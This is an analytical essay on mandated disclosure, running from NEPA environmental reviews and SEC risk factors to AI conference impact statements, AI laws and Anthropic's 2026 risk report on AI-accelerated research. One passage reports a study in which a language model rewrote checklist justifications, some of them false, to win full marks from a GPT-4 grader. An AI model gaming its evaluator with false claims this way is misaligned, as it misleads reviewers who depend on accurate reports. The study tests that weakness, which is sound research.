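Rawlins objects that a mitigated finding lets an agency skip the hardest part of the process, a serious comparison with other options. Her main example is the Longhorn pipeline in Texas, whose owners wanted to reuse a crude oil pipe more than 50 years old to carry petrol and jet fuel. The agencies approved it without writing an EIS, but with 40 mitigation measures, including leak detection and a captive breeding programme for an endangered salamander.

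The summary of their assessment gave a leak rate, after mitigation, of 0.00007 per mile per year, which comes to about two and a half leaks over 700 miles and the planned 50 years. The figure was misleadingly precise. The assessors had drawn a curve through one real data point and two hypothetical ones, and they admitted in the body of the document that the predictive power of their probabilities was "very limited". An appeals court nevertheless decided that a full statement would be a waste of time, since the agencies had already held hearings and produced 2,400 pages of analysis.

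Forty safety measures are a substantial result for a process that only requires disclosure. But their value depends on whether the company carries them out and whether they work. NEPA does not require agencies to monitor the results, as Karkkainen points out, so a project can do more damage than the finding allowed without anyone noticing. Legal Planet's *New CEQ Guidance on NEPA & Mitigation* (2011) reports that agencies didn't always carry out their mitigation plans, and that the public couldn't always see the results of any monitoring they did. That January, the Council on Environmental Quality issued guidance telling agencies to make firmer commitments.

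Little systematic evidence exists on how often agencies and developers break these promises. Culhane's audit of 29 American statements is mildly reassuring, because promises of mitigation were more accurate than other forecasts. But those promises were in full statements, which attract more attention than the short assessments where most mitigated findings appear. Karkkainen's argument is therefore a good reason to think that studies of full statements underestimate NEPA's effect, but it doesn't establish by how much.

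### What did it cost?

The best official figures on delay come from the Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025). For statements finished in 2024, the median time from the first notice to the final document was 2.2 years, down from 3.6 years in 2019. Of the 1,903 statements from 2010 to 2024, agencies completed 118 within a year and took between 13 and 14 years to complete 15.

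Because of these very slow reviews, the mean is much higher than the median, and each side of the debate tends to quote the one that suits it. R Street Institute's *Addressing NEPA-Related Infrastructure Delays* gives an average of 4.5 years. The Center for Progressive Reform, which defends the law, cites research that puts the median between two and four years. The median better describes a typical project, but someone planning a transmission line may reasonably worry about the slow ones. The council also counts periods when a review stopped for lack of funding or because the developer changed the plan, so neither figure measures how long the work itself takes.

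The documents are also long. Their median length peaked at 490 pages in 2016, according to the R Street Institute. The Clean Air Task Force found that the page limits Congress set in 2023 were associated with modestly shorter documents for energy projects.

Bagley (2026), in *The Costs of Federal Permitting*, blames the courts for most of the cost. An agency can always study one more alternative or consult one more expert, and it can't predict which omission a judge will object to. It therefore protects itself by studying and writing more than it otherwise would. Karkkainen (2002) made the same complaint, describing the resulting documents as large, costly and uninformative.

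Lawsuits are rare across all NEPA reviews but common for large projects. The Government Accountability Office reported that opponents filed 94 NEPA cases in 2011, a year in which agencies carried out tens of thousands of reviews. But Bennon and Wilson (2023) found that 28% of 355 large energy and transport projects that needed an EIS faced a lawsuit before construction, so an agency with a large and unpopular project has good reason to expect one.

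Defenders of NEPA say critics blame the law for delays that have other causes. Hudson argues that full statements are uncommon and do not take unreasonably long, and the Center for Progressive Reform found that environmental review is rarely the main cause of delay. Clean Air Task Force calculated that 91% of energy-related federal actions were excluded from fuller review. These defenses are right about the typical federal action, but they don't address complaints about the largest projects, which are the most likely to need a full statement.

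Bagley concludes that federal permitting laws, of which NEPA is only one, are a "substantial drag" on construction, but that existing studies can't show how large the drag is. Researchers can't count projects that nobody proposed, and officials might continue to do much of the same work even if Congress repealed the laws. The same gaps make the benefits hard to measure. Respondents to the Dutch telephone survey judged that, after allowing for cost and time, 40% of assessments had brought a large or reasonable benefit and 30% had brought none.

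Fear of lawsuits makes impact statements long and expensive, and it also gives agencies a reason to reduce a project's harm so that they don't have to write one. The law of December 2026 should test both ideas, because it gives agencies less to fear from judges. If Bagley is right about the cause of the cost, agencies should write shorter statements and finish them sooner. If Karkkainen is also right, they should become less willing to pay for measures that reduce harm, such as a bridge over the wetland.

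### Which account fits AI research?

Conferences can't rely on the information in impact statements alone to change what researchers build. Program chairs who read a statement decide only whether to publish the paper. The researchers could use the information, but they wrote it, so it can help them only if writing it or reading a reviewer's reply teaches them something new. Half of the researchers interviewed at Stanford said this had happened to them.

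Taylor's account fits companies and universities better than conferences. Ethics reviewers at NeurIPS see a few finished papers and then leave, whereas a specialist inside a laboratory could object to a dataset before anyone trained a model on it. A conference rule might still give that specialist the outside support Taylor thought insiders needed, because the specialist could warn colleagues that reviewers will raise the same objection.

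Outsiders have much less power over AI research than over American highways. They can criticise a published statement, but they can't sue over what it leaves out. The British planning officer is a more realistic model for a conference, because program chairs can also refuse permission or attach conditions, as NeurIPS did when it conditionally accepted eight papers in 2021. The main difference is that a planning officer sees the plans before construction starts, while program chairs see the research after it has been done.

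Researchers' values can change without lawyers or permanent staff, so such a change may be the most a conference can hope for from an impact statement alone. If it happened, some researchers should have kept discussing harm after the requirement lapsed. About a third of NeurIPS papers still discussed societal impact in 2021, though changed values may not be the reason.

Nothing in the conference rules works like Karkkainen's penalty. Most authors in the 2020 survey spent less than two hours on their statement, and nobody would redesign a project to save two hours. A long, demanding ethics review might persuade some authors to change a dataset or restrict a release to avoid it. But an author can also avoid a review by describing the risks too vaguely for any reviewer to flag, which is much easier than changing the research.

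## Why does required disclosure turn into standard text?

Standard text is often the easiest way to comply. Suppose a researcher has finished a paper and still has to write about its possible harms. She can paste in a ready-made sentence, such as ICML's default text, or spend an evening working out who might misuse her method. A simple model with invented numbers shows what her choice depends on.

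A specific statement takes her *c* = 6 hours longer than pasting. There is a chance *p* = 5% that a reviewer will judge the statement's quality and mark down a standard one, which would cost her *B* = 20 hours on average in revising and resubmitting. Naming a real risk also raises her chance of an ethics flag by *q* = 3 percentage points, and dealing with a flag takes *L* = 40 hours. Being specific pays only if

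*p* × *B* > *c* + *q* × *L*

Here the left side is 1 hour and the right side is 7.2 hours, so she pastes. The table changes some of the assumptions:

| Situation | Hours gained by being specific | Hours lost | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 1 | 7.2 | Paste |
| Candour never leads to a flag | 1 | 6 | Paste |
| Software cuts the extra writing to half an hour | 1 | 1.7 | Paste |
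| Both of these changes | 1 | 0.5 | Be specific |
| Reviewers check half of all statements | 10 | 7.2 | Be specific |
| The same, but the risk is serious and adds 50 points to the chance of a flag | 10 | 26 | Paste |

In the starting case, reviewers would have to check more than 36% of statements before the author would stop pasting standard text. The last row is the most worrying. An author with a serious risk to report would paste standard text even if reviewers checked every statement, because writing a frank one would gain her 20 hours and lose her 26. A requirement could therefore get frank statements only from people with little to admit.

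The model leaves out conscience and curiosity. Some authors will willingly spend an evening thinking about misuse, which may be why a few of the 2020 statements were so good. It also matters how risky authors believe it is to be frank. NeurIPS sent very few papers to its ethics advisers that year, so a frank statement was probably safe, but few authors could have known that at the time.

### Companies with more at stake

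Researchers may use standard text only because so little depends on what they write. Company risk disclosures are a good test of this because more depends on them. Since 2005, the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has required companies to describe their most significant risks in a "risk factors" section of the annual report. The SEC tells companies to avoid generic language, and shareholders can sue a company that misled them.

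Hope, Hu and Lu (2016), in *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures*, measured how specific the risk-factor sections were in 14,865 annual reports filed from 2006 to 2011. Their software counted names of people, places and organisations, along with dates, percentages and sums of money, and divided the total by the length of the section. By this measure, "Our China business heavily relies on Microsoft for supply" is specific, but it would not be if it left the region and supplier unnamed. A company could score well by listing its offices, but the scores agreed reasonably well with accounting students' ratings (a correlation of 0.51).

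On average, about 5% of the words were specific, a smaller share than in the rest of the annual report. The sections got longer over the period, but the number of specific words grew more slowly. Companies that spent heavily on research, and so had more secrets to protect, were vaguer. This fits the model, in which authors who lose more by giving details give fewer of them.

Specific text was useful to people who knew how to read it. Morgan Stanley's analysts had to publish an optimistic and a pessimistic value for each share as well as a best estimate. A wide gap between the optimistic and pessimistic values should mean the price is likely to end up far from the best estimate. In a sample of 627 cases, this was reliably true only for companies that described their risk factors in highly specific terms. Share prices also moved slightly more when a company filed a more specific report, by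 about 0.08 percentage points for a typical increase in specificity, compared with an average movement of 4%.

Companies may avoid specific disclosure, even if it helps investors, because vague text protects them better in court. A US law of 1995 protects companies from some lawsuits over their forecasts if they published "meaningful" warnings alongside them. The congressional report on the law said that boilerplate would not be enough. But *Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate?* (2018) examined 144 lawsuits in which a judge ruled on the warnings, and found that judges were less likely to rule vaguer and longer risk factors inadequate. Going from fairly specific to fairly vague text (the 25th to the 75th percentile) lowered the probability of such a ruling by 13.7%. The same step in length lowered it by 7.6%.

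The judges' reasoning helps explain this. They most often rejected a company's warnings for leaving out an important risk, and a vague warning covers more possibilities than a precise one. Some judges treated length as a sign of substance. One accepted a company's warnings because they were "virtually identical to language approved by the Ninth Circuit", a federal appeals court. That ruling gives lawyers a reason to advise clients to copy approved warnings.

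SEC staff also seem to have encouraged copying, though much less. They sent letters criticising the risk factors in about 5% of the 33,725 company-years in the study, and were slightly less likely to do so if the text resembled other companies' in the same industry. In a sample of 200 letters, they asked companies to add a risk 57 times and to remove one 7 times. A director at one of the four largest accounting firms told the researchers that his firm keeps a database of risk factors and SEC letters to help clients write their own risk factors.

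These are correlations, and the companies with vaguer warnings may have written warnings that were better in some way the study didn't measure. Its lawsuit results cover only companies that had already been sued. But research by Allen Huang and Amy Zang, summarised by HKUST (2022), also found that the legal language of risk disclosures protects companies against litigation.

Companies gain this protection by mentioning risks, whereas researchers submitting to AI conferences may fear that mentioning a risk will draw an ethics flag. As a result, companies list many risks, at a length few researchers would attempt, but they stay vague because the protection doesn't depend on detail. Removing the penalty for disclosing risks may therefore produce longer lists without making them more specific.

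Shortening the lists may not help ordinary readers much either. The SEC now requires a two-page summary from any company with more than 15 pages of risk factors. In an experiment described in the American Accounting Association's *Connecting the Dots*, a summary of this kind made no difference to the judgments of 100 private investors.

Standard text is useful in one way, because departures from it stand out. *Lazy Prices* (Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, 2020) studied US company reports from 1995 to 2014 and found that companies typically repeat their previous wording, and that changes in wording helped to predict a company's future share returns. Conference statements lack this advantage because each one describes a new project and has no earlier version to compare it with.

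### AI in the risk factors

In *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues (2025) searched more than 30,000 US annual reports for mentions of AI. The share of companies that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024. In the latest year, 26% of companies mentioned AI in their risk factors but not in the description of their business. Some of these companies may be exposed to other people's AI, for example through fraud, but others may have added the topic because other companies had. The researchers also read 444 sentences from 50 companies and found that many were generic or said little about remedies, though they didn't count them.

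In *The AI Risk Observatory*, Jaworski and Sutton (2026) used a language model to grade each mention of AI risk in 9,821 annual reports from British listed companies as boilerplate, moderate or substantive. A substantive passage had to explain how the risk arises and give concrete controls, named systems or measurable targets. In 2025, 41.2% of reports mentioned AI as a risk, up from 2.8% in 2020, but only 4.3% of all reports did so substantively. Among reports that mentioned a risk, the substantive share has stayed at about 10% since 2023, even as the number of such reports has multiplied.

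Only about 11% of those reports counted as boilerplate, but another 78.5% fell in the middle grade, "moderate". Jaworski and Sutton give "AI regulation may affect our compliance obligations" as an example of a moderate passage. Almost any company that uses AI could write that sentence, so it would also be boilerplate under a stricter definition. They describe the grades as approximate and the line between moderate and substantive as subjective.

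Companies wrote far more readily about possible harm than about actual harm. Only four reports in the collection described an incident that AI had already caused. Jaworski and Sutton think companies report incidents elsewhere, which is probably part of the explanation. But a warning about future harm also commits a company to very little, unlike an admission of past harm, which could help someone sue it. Jaworski and Sutton list fear of liability among several possible reasons for vagueness, along with inexperience and a wish to show regulators that the company knows about the subject.

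Disclosure was also more common where the rules were stricter. In 2025, 57.8% of reports from London's main market mentioned AI risk, compared with 6.4% from AIM, its market for smaller companies. AIM companies must still describe their principal risks, but the UK Corporate Governance Code doesn't apply to them. They are also smaller and may use less AI, so the rules may not explain the whole difference. Still, the pattern resembles what happened at NeurIPS, where most authors stopped writing statements once they no longer had to.

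### When reviewers do read the statement

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) judges every grant proposal on two criteria, intellectual merit and "broader impacts", so someone is sure to read what applicants write about each. The NSF defines broader impacts as the potential to benefit society and help achieve specific, desired outcomes. The model predicts that applicants will take more trouble over this section when reviewers are sure to score it.

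Impact statements can become standard text when applicants copy from one another. In Telliel and Chen's *Ruminations on the NSF Broader Impacts Criterion*, Telliel reports interviews with 18 researchers at Worcester Polytechnic Institute in Massachusetts, all but one of whom had served on NSF review panels. Many had learned to write the broader impacts section by reading colleagues' proposals, which often promised outreach to schools. One had heard that people repeat each other's successful plans. Another complained that applicants who don't care "just do the bare minimum, and they still go through". Chen, who advises the university's researchers on these plans, finds that many want a ready-made activity they can adapt.

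These are the views of a few people at one university, whom Telliel chose partly for their experience with NSF grants. But they suggest that *B*, the model's penalty for being caught with standard text, depends on whether reviewers object to it. If reviewers accept a familiar plan, *B* is close to zero, and even checking every proposal makes little difference. Checking may even encourage copying, since a plan that has already won a grant is the safest one to use. One interviewee also thought that researchers feel little accountability once they have the money, although the NSF requires regular reports.

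The criterion rewards applicants for promising benefits. An applicant who names a possible harm gains nothing and could lose to a rival who lists only benefits, though some applicants may still disclose harms.

### The general case against mandated disclosure

The law professors Ben-Shahar and Schneider (2010) think these failures are typical. In *The Failure of Mandated Disclosure*, they surveyed research on rules that make one party give another standard information before a decision. Their examples include loan terms, the risks of surgery, the small print of online contracts and the rights that US police read to suspects. They concluded that such rules regularly fail and that the failure is "inherent in the technique".

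Ben-Shahar and Schneider mainly argue that too many things have to go right for disclosure to work. Lawmakers must choose the right information and describe it clearly. The people disclosing it must interpret the rule, gather the facts and present them, even if they would prefer not to. Readers must then notice the information, understand it and use it to make a better choice. As an illustration, if there were six such steps and each succeeded 80% of the time, all six would succeed only about a quarter of the time. Ben-Shahar and Schneider add that disclosure rules can do harm by taking the place of better regulation, since lawmakers can pass one and feel they have dealt with the problem.

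*The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure* (The Regulatory Review, 2015) describes an "accumulation problem". Even if each disclosure is short and clear, people face too many to attend to them all. This applies quite well to conferences. A reader could easily read one good impact statement, but the 2020 NeurIPS papers contained almost 1,900 statements, and nobody had the job of reading them all.

One defense of disclosure rules is that things could be worse without them. An essay whose abstract appears on Private Law Theory accepts that consumers struggle with disclosures, but notes that many of the rules exist because of what companies did when they could write their own fine print. Consumers struggle with fine print too, and companies exploit that. Similarly, AI researchers almost never mentioned harm in their papers before NeurIPS asked them to.

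A stronger reply is that disclosure can work when experts read it. Ben-Shahar and Schneider mostly have in mind an inexperienced person dealing with an expert, such as a patient facing a surgeon. According to *Tmi?*, a review of their later book, they judge disclosure by whether it equips people to make a well-informed decision. An environmental impact statement can fail that test for nearly everyone who lives near a planned highway and still succeed if one biologist reads it, finds a mistake and tells a lawyer. The Morgan Stanley analysts were also expert readers, and they did better when companies gave them details.

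Ben-Shahar and Schneider anticipate this reply. They argue that expert intermediaries are usually a substitute for mandated disclosure and can work without it. That is often true of consumer goods, because a magazine can buy toasters and test them. It is less true of information that only insiders have. Outsiders can't learn which alternatives a highway department rejected, or which misuses a research group noticed while testing its model, unless the department or the group reveals them. For these cases the reply seems right, provided that an expert reader exists and can use the information, but conference statements have mostly lacked such a reader.

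Their test also leaves out the effect on the writer. A statement meant to make researchers think can succeed even if nobody reads it, but it fails if the researcher pastes in a standard sentence instead of thinking.

### What language models change

A language model can now write a specific-looking statement in seconds. In the model at the start of this section, making statements easier to write did not by itself make the researcher candid, because naming a real risk could still get her paper flagged. But now she can ask a language model for a detailed paragraph about a minor harm that no reviewer will mind. This takes her half an hour at most and carries no penalty, so she prefers it to pasting standard text. If many researchers reason this way, statements will become more specific without revealing more about serious risks, and measures like the one Hope and colleagues used will become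 less informative. Jaworski and Sutton cite a similar concern that generative AI may make the text of company reports less reliable.

Software can also check what authors write. The best evidence on this is the 2024 NeurIPS trial mentioned earlier, which Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues (2024) describe in *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers*. Authors volunteered for the trial. For each of the 15 checklist questions, OpenAI's GPT-4 read the paper, the author's answer and the official guidelines, then commented and gave a score. Reviewers never saw the results.

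The researchers received 234 submissions, covering 184 different papers. GPT-4 marked at least 8 of the 15 answers in every one as needing improvement. Of the 63 authors who completed surveys before and after receiving its comments, about 70% found the comments useful, and the same share planned to change their paper or checklist. Authors also complained, most often that the comments were inaccurate (20 of the 52 who reported a problem) or too strict (14).

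Most of the changes seem to have been to the checklist form. Of the 35 authors who described what they would change, 14 mentioned better justifications for their checklist answers and 6 mentioned more detail about experiments, data or computing. Authors submitted 40 papers twice and rewrote at least one justification in 39 of them. More than half of the rewritten justifications at least doubled in length. Only three authors changed their answer on societal impacts from "not applicable" to "yes". All of these authors had volunteered for extra checking, so others would probably do less.

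GPT-4 was particularly unreliable on ethics. The researchers ran it several times on the same papers. On 14 questions, its scores varied much less between runs on one paper than between different papers. But on the question about whether the research followed the NeurIPS code of ethics, running it again changed the score about as much as switching to another paper. Newer models may be steadier, but a checker that is good at spotting missing error bars isn't necessarily good at ethics.

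The researchers then tested whether an author could cheat, though none is known to have done so. They had a second language model use GPT-4's comments to rewrite the justifications, leaving the papers unchanged. After three attempts, scores had risen on 14 of the 15 questions. Some of the new justifications were false. One described hardware that the paper never mentioned, and another gave a made-up web address for the code. GPT-4 gave these full marks. If a conference used such a score to accept or reject papers, it would reward authors for wording that the software scores highly, much as judges have rewarded companies for using approved wording.

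More recent evidence on machine reviewing comes from ordinary peer review. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026) had three language models review 50 papers submitted to ICLR 2026. OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote an average of 3,447 words per review and gave a mean score of 6.8, while human reviewers averaged 454 words and a score of 4.3. The other two models gave even higher scores, which barely distinguished accepted papers from rejected ones. The machine reviews also tended to include generic criticism, so boilerplate may be appearing in reviews too.

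After the researchers adjusted for length, GPT-5's reviews included about as many of the human reviewers' concerns as another human's review did. Reviews by language models more often suggested new experiments or analyses, while human reviews more often asked for clarifications and changes to the text. If this held for ethics, machine reviews might lead authors to do more than add a paragraph, though the NeurIPS trial gives some reason for doubt.

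Conferences differ on whether reviewers may use AI. Of 63 AI conferences that Fichtl and colleagues surveyed in May 2026, 13 banned it, 32 allowed some uses, and 17 had no policy. The remaining one, AAAI 2026, gave every paper in its main track an AI review.

Language models could help most with the accumulation problem. Jaworski and Sutton used one to find and grade AI risks in thousands of annual reports, and a conference could do the same with its impact statements. But a program that only reads text can't tell a real test from an invented one. In the NeurIPS trial, GPT-4 missed a false web address, but anyone who tried to open it would have found that the code wasn't there.

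## What happens when AI developers must report risks themselves?

Developers' risk reports can be much franker than conference statements, but outsiders can check only part of their contents. The best-documented case is a 186-page report published in August 2026 by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Evaluators who read a private version found that it expressed less certainty than the public one about how much AI was speeding up the company's research.

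The largest dangers now come from models, and a company can release a model without submitting a paper. It can also use a powerful model internally without releasing it. Conference program chairs have no say in either decision, so legislators and the companies themselves now set the reporting rules.

### What the law requires

Since August 2, 2025, the European Union's AI Act has covered new general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. Developers of models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. Developers must keep technical documentation for regulators and publish a summary of their training data, with some exemptions for open models.

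The Act places heavier duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", which it presumes if training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. These developers must also test the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how to meet these duties. Companies that don't sign it must show that they comply in another way.

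Under the code's safety chapter, a developer writes a report on each model's risks and safeguards and sends it to the European Commission's AI Office. The report must consider at least four dangers: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of human control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The developer has to publish a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, so the main reader is the regulator.

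California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, makes more of the reporting public. Large developers must publish a framework that explains how they assess and manage catastrophic risk. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model, summarising the results of these assessments. A risk is catastrophic if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Developers also send summaries of the risks from models they use internally to the state's emergency services office, normally every three months.

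New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, so nobody can study compliance with it yet. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators bring it closer to California's law. That same month, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, so neither state's rules are certain to last.

| | EU AI Act and code | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
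|---|---|---|---|
| In force | August 2025; fines since August 2026 | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Trigger for the main duties | Training above 10^25 operations, or designation by the Commission | Training above 10^26 operations and annual revenue above $500 million | Similar to California's |
| Main reader of the risk assessment | The AI Office | The public; the state for internal use | Similar to California's |
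| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

For a company with revenue of $10 billion a year, the maximum penalty would be $300 million under the European law and $1 million per violation under the Californian one. If developers learn to train models more efficiently, an equally dangerous model could fall below thresholds based on training compute, though the European Commission can still designate such a model as a systemic risk.

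In both California and Europe, developers are the first to judge the risks of their own models. California's law mostly imposes a procedural duty. A developer that found a serious risk, reported it honestly and followed its own framework could still release the model. The European rules go further, because developers must also reduce systemic risks, and signatories to the code agree not to proceed with a model whose risks they judge unacceptable.

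### Law and company policy

Several companies had written safety policies before these laws existed. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, lists eight companies with such policies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. In February 2026, Anthropic expected to publish a risk report every three to six months under its policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in addition to the "system card" it issues with each model. It wrote a separate framework to comply with California's law.

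The distinction matters because a company can rewrite its own policy. The contents page of Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists several changes since the previous report, including a new threshold for AI-automated research, a new scope for redactions and new arrangements for outside review. No legislator had to approve these changes, though they may have been improvements.

California's law makes a developer's framework partly enforceable, since the attorney general can seek a penalty if the developer doesn't follow it. But the developer decides most of what the framework contains, and can change it by publishing the new version and the reasons for the change. A developer can therefore make the law easier to comply with by promising less.

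### Canada's older test

Canada has had a similar requirement for its federal departments since April 2020. Before a department uses software to make or support decisions about people, such as visa applicants, it must complete a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment and publish the result. The answers produce a score that places the system at one of four impact levels. At the two highest levels, a human must make the final decision.

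This gives the form more force than a conference statement, but it also gives departments a reason to aim for a low score. A department that earns at least 80% of the points for mitigation gets a 15% deduction from its risk score. A system that scores 58% of the maximum would be at the third level, but the deduction lowers its score to below 50%, which puts it at the second level, where software may make decisions on its own. The deduction is reasonable if the safeguards work, but the department itself answers the questions about them.

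Compliance is hard to measure. Departments had published only a few dozen assessments by late 2025, when the government released a register of more than 400 AI systems. Not all of those systems needed one, because many don't make decisions about people and the rule exempts software that departments were already using in 2020. The published assessments don't show which ones are missing, so to count violations, someone would have to go through the register and decide which systems needed an assessment.

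### What developers publish about social impacts

When companies choose what to report, they write little about bias, energy use or working conditions. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) examined what developers published with 186 model releases, along with 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. They scored the reporting on seven subjects: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance between groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the treatment of workers who label data and moderate content.

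A score of 0 meant that the developer reported no evaluation. A vague mention such as "Our model can exhibit X" earned 1, a concrete result with little explanation earned 2, and a result with enough detail to understand it earned 3. A statement close to boilerplate was therefore enough to earn 1, yet developers averaged only 0.77, compared with 2.64 for third parties.

That comparison exaggerates the gap. Reuel and colleagues found the third-party studies by searching for evaluations of each subject, so a paper on bias was included because it evaluated bias. If it had also been given zeros for the other six subjects, it could not have averaged more than 0.43. The third-party average must therefore leave out subjects that a study didn't address, whereas a developer that ignored a subject scored zero on it.

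The quarterly figures for the 186 releases average about 0.56, so the developers' overall average of 0.77 presumably includes material they published later. By either figure, the typical developer did less than mention each subject vaguely.

Averages by year, calculated from the same quarterly figures, show what has changed:

| Year of release | Models | Bias | Sensitive content | Environment | All seven subjects |
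|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 17 | 0.94 | 1.12 | 1.71 | 0.84 |
| 2023 | 38 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 2024 | 74 | 0.58 | 0.94 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| 2025, to September | 47 | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.23 | 0.42 |

Reuel and colleagues found that reporting declined within companies, though some of the overall decline could also come from new companies that never reported much. Meta, for example, published detailed evaluations of bias with its early models and only vague mentions with its latest one. The trend is less clear for bias than for the environment, because the bias score jumped to 1.09 in the third quarter of 2025, though that figure covers only 11 models.

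The decline in environmental reporting is the most telling, since developers had already shown they knew how to report energy use and emissions. One of the ten developers Reuel and colleagues interviewed called the environment "a touchy subject" and said companies reported nothing because they didn't want to look bad. Another said evaluations often happen only if they help sell the product or "if regulation forces us". The cost-benefit model of standard text would predict this, because developers risked looking bad if they reported candidly and faced no penalty if they said nothing.

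The one model in the data from the second quarter of 2020 is almost certainly GPT-3, the subject of the longest NeurIPS statement that year. GPT-3 averaged 1.29, about three times the figure for 2025. One unusually careful paper can't prove that the conference rule was responsible, but most models released since then faced no comparable requirement.

New laws in California and the EU won't necessarily reverse the decline, because a company could comply fully with both and still score close to zero on the environment. California's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out bias, ordinary pollution and low pay. The EU requires developers to document a model's known or estimated energy use, but they can give that figure to regulators without publishing it.

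Conversely, a company with a low score may have written a great deal about bioweapons or cyberattacks, because Reuel and colleagues excluded evaluations of those dangers from their data. They also judged only how much detail developers gave, not whether the tests were sound. They finished collecting documents in October 2025, before California's law took effect, so their results can't show whether developers complied with it, but they do provide a baseline. Repeating the scoring on models from 2026 could show whether the laws changed anything.

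Outsiders can make up for some of the missing reports. A university can test a released model for bias without the company's help, but it can't find out how much electricity the company used to train the model or what it paid the people who labelled the data. Developers mentioned those workers in only 8% of their release documents, and third parties hardly covered them either.

### Anthropic's first risk report

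Anthropic's reports mainly cover catastrophic risks, and outside experts have checked several of the reports. One section deals with automated research and development (R&D), in which AI systems build better AI systems. If this makes progress much faster, a dangerous model could arrive before anyone has prepared for it.

METR (2026) reviewed that section of the first report, from February 2026, and agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but did not think Anthropic had shown this. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used its model, and METR criticised the survey's size, wording and range of answers. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

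METR agreed with the report's conclusion because of information that had come out since, including its own tests of the model. It would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone. In response, Anthropic planned changes to the public report, and METR revised its review to reflect them. This is good evidence that an expert reader can improve a risk report. A conference reviewer could not have noticed the missing answer, because authors don't hand over their raw data.

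One of METR's criticisms that later proved important was that Anthropic's argument overlooked how much AI could speed up research before it could do all the research itself. METR repeated this criticism in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026).

### How much faster was Anthropic's research?

In its August report, Anthropic kept its rating of the risk from automated R&D at "low". A security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), noted that the company was less sure of this than before because its models now scored too high on its best tests for the results to be informative. The company also acknowledged signs of acceleration, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

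The exact amount mattered because Anthropic had set a warning threshold at a doubling. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that to meet this threshold, the company must see, or expect to see, its models' capabilities improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. Automation must also be a plausible cause, rather than, say, more computing power.

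In its public report, Anthropic wrote that the speed-up from AI was significant but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic gave a central estimate of just below two in the private version, and thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But the company also wrote there that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97.

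The public sentence matched Anthropic's best estimate but was misleading about how close the company was to the threshold. A reader could have taken "not yet by a factor of 2" to mean 1.3 or 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording also left out the company's doubt about which side of the threshold it was on, which is what a warning threshold is supposed to reveal.

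METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 5, 2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low, and found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

METR published a broader study the same day, based on benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training data and interviews with staff. Most of the team concluded that by October, Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. They subjectively estimated that AI caused roughly 80% of the increase. The study describes October, so it doesn't by itself show that the August report was wrong about July.

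Staff reported a much larger effect in informal polls on the company's chat system, saying that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, on average. METR gave this little weight because a researcher who sets up an experiment quickly may still have to wait for the results. This is a reason to be cautious about risk reports that rely on what employees believe.

### What Anthropic removed

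Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic described these redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

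The remaining public evidence is weaker. Much of it rests on an index that combines many benchmarks. In METR's main analysis, Anthropic's scores on this index rose about 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before. Other reasonable assumptions about how hard the tasks were give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. A sceptic with only the public evidence could reasonably doubt that the company was close to a doubling. METR acknowledged that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

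Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder in charge of its scaling policy, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, according to Brinsa. He agreed that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster.

This excuse for redacting is better than most, because if the danger is that AI advances too fast, publishing a guide to speeding it up could cause the harm the report is about. But the argument also suits a company that wants to keep information from competitors, and only someone who has seen the redacted passages can judge how many needed to be removed. California's law has the same problem. It lets developers redact trade secrets and security details, though they must describe and justify the redactions and keep the full version for five years.

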